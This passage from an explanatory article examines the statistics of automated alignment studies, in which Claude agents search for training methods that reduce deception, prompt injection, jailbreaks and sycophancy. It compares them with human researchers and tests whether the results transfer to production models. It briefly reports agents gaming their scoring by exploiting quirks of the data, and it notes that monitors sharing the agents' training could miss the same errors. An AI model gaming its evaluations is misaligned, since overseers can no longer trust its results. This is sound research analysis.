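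*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which appeared before the August study, argues that optimisation leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that AI systems with shared training may make correlated errors. Chen and colleagues reply that their study is safer because they used benchmarks instead of fallible human judgement to determine whether a method works. This reduces the risk from poor human judgement but doesn't remove noise or blind spots in the benchmarks. Claude models also served as the agents, the monitors and the Petri judge, so a mistake they all share could have passed every check.

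### Audits from the bottom of the leaderboard to the top

Chen and colleagues audited four methods for each of two failures to find out whether a higher tuning score means safer behaviour. They ran 100 Petri audits per method. Lower audit scores indicate safer behaviour.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
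| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. For deception, the lowest-ranked of the four methods did significantly worse than no training, even though its tuning score was slightly positive.

Chen and colleagues warn that four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the benefits really level off. The tuning benchmarks may stop predicting behaviour in audits once a method does reasonably well. The small models may already be close to the safest behaviour they can reach in 30 minutes of training. Or safety may keep improving, but by less for each extra point of tuning score.

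The audits were also too few to separate the better methods. On deception, the winner scored 0.2 points worse than the middle method, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. Detecting a difference of 0.4 points, like the one between the top two prompt-injection methods, would take about 1,000 audits of each method. Spreading those 2,000 audits over 20 methods would compare any two less precisely but give better evidence on whether higher-ranked methods are generally safer.

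A team that chooses by tuning score alone can pick the less safe of two methods, as an experiment on novelty shows. Chen and colleagues repeated two searches but allowed only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. For sycophancy, the best tuning score rose from 23% to 34%, but the new winner did worse in the audits than the old one. For power seeking, both winners had tuning scores of 41%, but the novel method was much safer in the audits. With only one new search for each failure, the experiment doesn't show whether novelty helps or harms.

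### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team trained a model with each idea using three random seeds. For all seven failures, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

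The agents' lead over the best human idea was much larger for jailbreaks, where they closed 67% of the gap and it closed 10%, than for deception, where they closed 82% and it closed 68%. The winner's curse could account for a substantial part of the 14-point lead on deception, but the 57-point lead on jailbreaks is far too large for it to explain.

The comparison favored the agents in two ways. The agents could see a score, revise the method and try again, while the human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. For a typical failure, the agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the human figure was the best of one to seven ideas. The three seeds made the human scores more precise but didn't let the researchers improve their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that agents could find promising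 methods for people to refine.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average over several searches, while the six human ideas averaged 20%. Repeating the search shows that the agents can reliably reach high scores, but it doesn't remove the bias, because each search's result is still its highest score. To judge the quality of the ideas, the team could compare the agents' average first attempt with the average human idea, using three seeds for each.

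The unequal comparison may still help a team decide how to spend money. At the study's rate of $150 an hour, eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200, more than it costs to run the agents for a 48-hour search.

### One search is one observation

To find out which parts of their setup helped the agents, Chen and colleagues also repeated the sycophancy search with parts removed and recorded the best score over the first 150 methods. The best score was 23.3% with the full setup, 17.1% without the shared forum, 20.7% with neither internet access nor the literature survey, and 29.4% with a stored survey but no internet access.

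Each condition had only one search. A search may produce 150 scores, but it provides one observation of how well that setup works, just as 6,000 responses from one trained model provide one observation of a training method. These results suggest that noise could account for differences of about 6 points, since removing internet access while keeping a survey appeared to help by about that much, and removing the forum appeared to hurt by the same amount.

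Chen and colleagues call these results suggestive and say that repeats of the same condition differed more from each other than the conditions did. If the standard deviation between searches were only 6 points, reliably detecting a 6-point effect would take about 16 searches per condition.

The team also properly repeated a comparison between searches that started from a human idea and searches in which the agents chose their own direction. It ran 30 of each, and the two groups performed similarly. This sample size gave a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations across searches, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

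For jailbreaks, the team also compared three ways of starting a search, with seven searches each. Giving the five agents five different human ideas made their early methods more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods and didn't improve the final score. With seven searches per condition, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 SDs or more.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026), reached a different conclusion about varied starting points. It found that agents made faster progress and reached higher scores when each began with a different research direction. The tasks and models differed from those in the August study, so both findings could be right, but the April finding rests on much less replication, with only one team of nine agents per condition.

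### Earlier automated studies and transfer to production

The April study also shows that a method may score well on one task but not work on other tasks or on a larger model. Its nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct labels. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000, while two researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days.

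The agents had found their methods on chat data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code.

When Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the result doesn't show that the 0.97 method failed in production. A single trial also can't show how often such methods transfer. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting judgements from the larger model was too simple, but they also say the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

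Wen and colleagues let the agents submit answers for scoring without limit, and say this made cheating worse. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but used the same tricks.

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (March 2026) had tried a narrower search in *A3*. An agent adjusted the data mix and training settings over 30 rounds to fix one safety failure in a small open model. They trained on one set of prompts, chose settings using another, and held out clearly different kinds of prompt for a further test. On an outside benchmark not used in the search, the sycophancy rate fell from 68% to 42%, each with a margin of about 2.5 points. This is strong evidence that the fix worked for that model.

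The result was much weaker on a second model, Llama 3.1, where the measured failure rate fell by little more than 2 points. When Zhang and colleagues trained this model with the settings they had chosen by hand for the first one, its score on a knowledge test dropped from 46% to 12%. They also aimed to keep losses on capability tests to 1% or less, but the scores' 2.5-point margin of error is too wide to show whether they succeeded. They report no test on a production model.

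In a more ambitious production test in the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is much better than the April result, but the agent had tuned its methods on the same kind of Petri audit. The 65% is therefore the highest of many tuning scores and needs confirmation on a test that the agent didn't optimise for. Anthropic also notes that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

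### Another way to spend the same money

If each main search had stopped after 120 methods instead of 160, the winner's expected lead over the average would have fallen by only about 4%, assuming the methods were independent draws from a bell curve. The actual loss could be larger, because agents build on earlier results, or close to zero if a search had already stopped improving.

The team could have used the 40 saved training runs to test the five leading methods, with eight new runs each. If each new model answered 200 fresh items and the run-to-run SD were 3 points, as in the running example, the standard error of each method's failure rate would be about 1.6 points. The new runs would provide an estimate of the winner's effect without the bias from the search, a measurement of the variation between seeds, and some evidence on whether the winner was better than the runners-up. The team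 could reliably separate two methods only if their failure rates differed by more than about 6 points.

The team could also have kept all 1,601 methods and repeated every training run. Because most of the money went on the agents' time, this would have raised the combined cost of agents and training, excluding grading, by less than a fifth. Concentrating the repeats on the leading methods would be a better use of the money, because most of the methods were never candidates for adoption.

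Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so other researchers can run this check. Training each of the ten reported methods ten more times would take about 50 GPU-hours, or $125 at the price given earlier, plus the cost of grading.
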